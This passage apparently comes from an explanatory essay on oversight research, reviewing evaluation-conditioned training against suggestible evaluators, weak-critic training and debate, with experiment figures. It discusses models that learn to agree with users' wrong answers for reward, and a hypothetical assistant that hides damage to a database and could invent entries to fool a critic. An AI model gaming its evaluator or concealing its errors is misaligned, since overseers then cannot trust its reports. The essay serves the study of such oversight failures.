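Developers sometimes know how their feedback is wrong but lack the resources to improve it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. The model can then learn which kinds of answer please a careless evaluator and which please a strict one. After training, developers describe a strict evaluator in every prompt.

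In their main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged users' answers to one-digit addition problems. The simulated evaluator had a "suggestibility" s, which set the reward for agreeing with the user:

| User's answer | Reward if the model says "correct" | Reward if the model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The larger of 1 and s | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

If a user claims that 3 + 4 = 8, the model receives a reward of 1 for correcting the mistake and a reward of s for agreeing. Correcting the mistake earns more if s is 0.6, but agreeing earns more if s is 1.4 or any other value above 1.

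In training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If the values were evenly spread, s averaged 1, so a model that did not know s could expect the same reward for accepting a wrong answer as for rejecting it. Agreeing with a right answer always earned more reward than disagreeing, so a model that did not know s could agree every time and had nothing to gain from checking the sum. A model that knew s could learn to correct mistakes when s was below 1 and accept them when it was above 1.

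Harris and colleagues trained nine models with accurate descriptions, nine without any and nine with descriptions shuffled between examples. They then tested all 27 with a description of an evaluator with no suggestibility, a level that had not appeared in training.

| Training | False positives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
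| Shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Accurate descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The two figures for the untrained model add up to 100%, which suggests that Harris and colleagues counted false positives as a share of all problems rather than only those with wrong answers. If half the users' answers were wrong, the untrained model accepted nearly all of them.

The average of 21.6% combines two different outcomes. Six of the nine models learned to follow the description, while the other three kept agreeing with users. If those three stayed at about 47%, the other six averaged about 9%. The method therefore worked well in most runs, but a developer would need accurate test questions to find out whether a particular run had failed.

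This test was also easier than the situation the method is meant for. Whenever s was below 1, the rewards already favoured the truth, so the model only had to apply what it had learned from fairly strict evaluators to a stricter one. Evaluators who never see the hidden damage in a database would provide no such examples. The model could presumably also do the sums without help, so it did not have to work out anything the evaluator had missed.

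A second experiment came closer to this harder case because all the training data was biased. Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political writing from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with each example labelled by viewpoint. They then asked the model for unbiased writing. An AI grader rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. The grader and the model that wrote the training examples came from the same company, and Harris and colleagues treat the result as only indicative.

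In effect, this method deliberately trains an evaluation simulator and then uses it to simulate an evaluator who makes no mistakes. This produces honest answers only if the simulated evaluator's judgments match the truth. The model might instead simulate an evaluator who is strict about visible mistakes but still never opens the database.

### Help from critiques and debate

An AI assistant can also point out problems that an evaluator would miss. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a way to train on such criticism. A weak model reads a question and a stronger model's answer, then writes a critique without seeing a correct answer or having to give a verdict. With the critique in its prompt, the strong model shows what a better answer would look like, and it is then trained to answer that way without the critique.

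The method assumes that the critique is useful and doesn't mislead. In the database example, a critic that reads only the report cannot tell sound work from hidden damage. It can still object that the report gives no evidence and ask for a list pairing each deleted record with its remaining copy. The strong model knows what it deleted and could supply the list, but the critic would need access to the database to notice if the model invented entries.

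Debate gives the evaluator arguments from both sides. Palod and colleagues' study of exam answers included a simple version, where one group saw arguments for and against each answer but not the model's full reasoning or the official solution. The gap between this group's approval rates for correct and incorrect answers was about 21 percentage points. It was 16 points for people who saw only an argument in favour and 6 for those who saw only the answer. The groups were small, so these differences could be due to chance.

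Debate should help most when one side can point to something the evaluator can check. If an opposing AI claims that the assistant deleted a particular customer's record that had no duplicate, the evaluator can settle this by looking up one record instead of reviewing thousands. An evaluator who can't open the database has to decide which AI to believe, and may find a false accusation as convincing as a true one.
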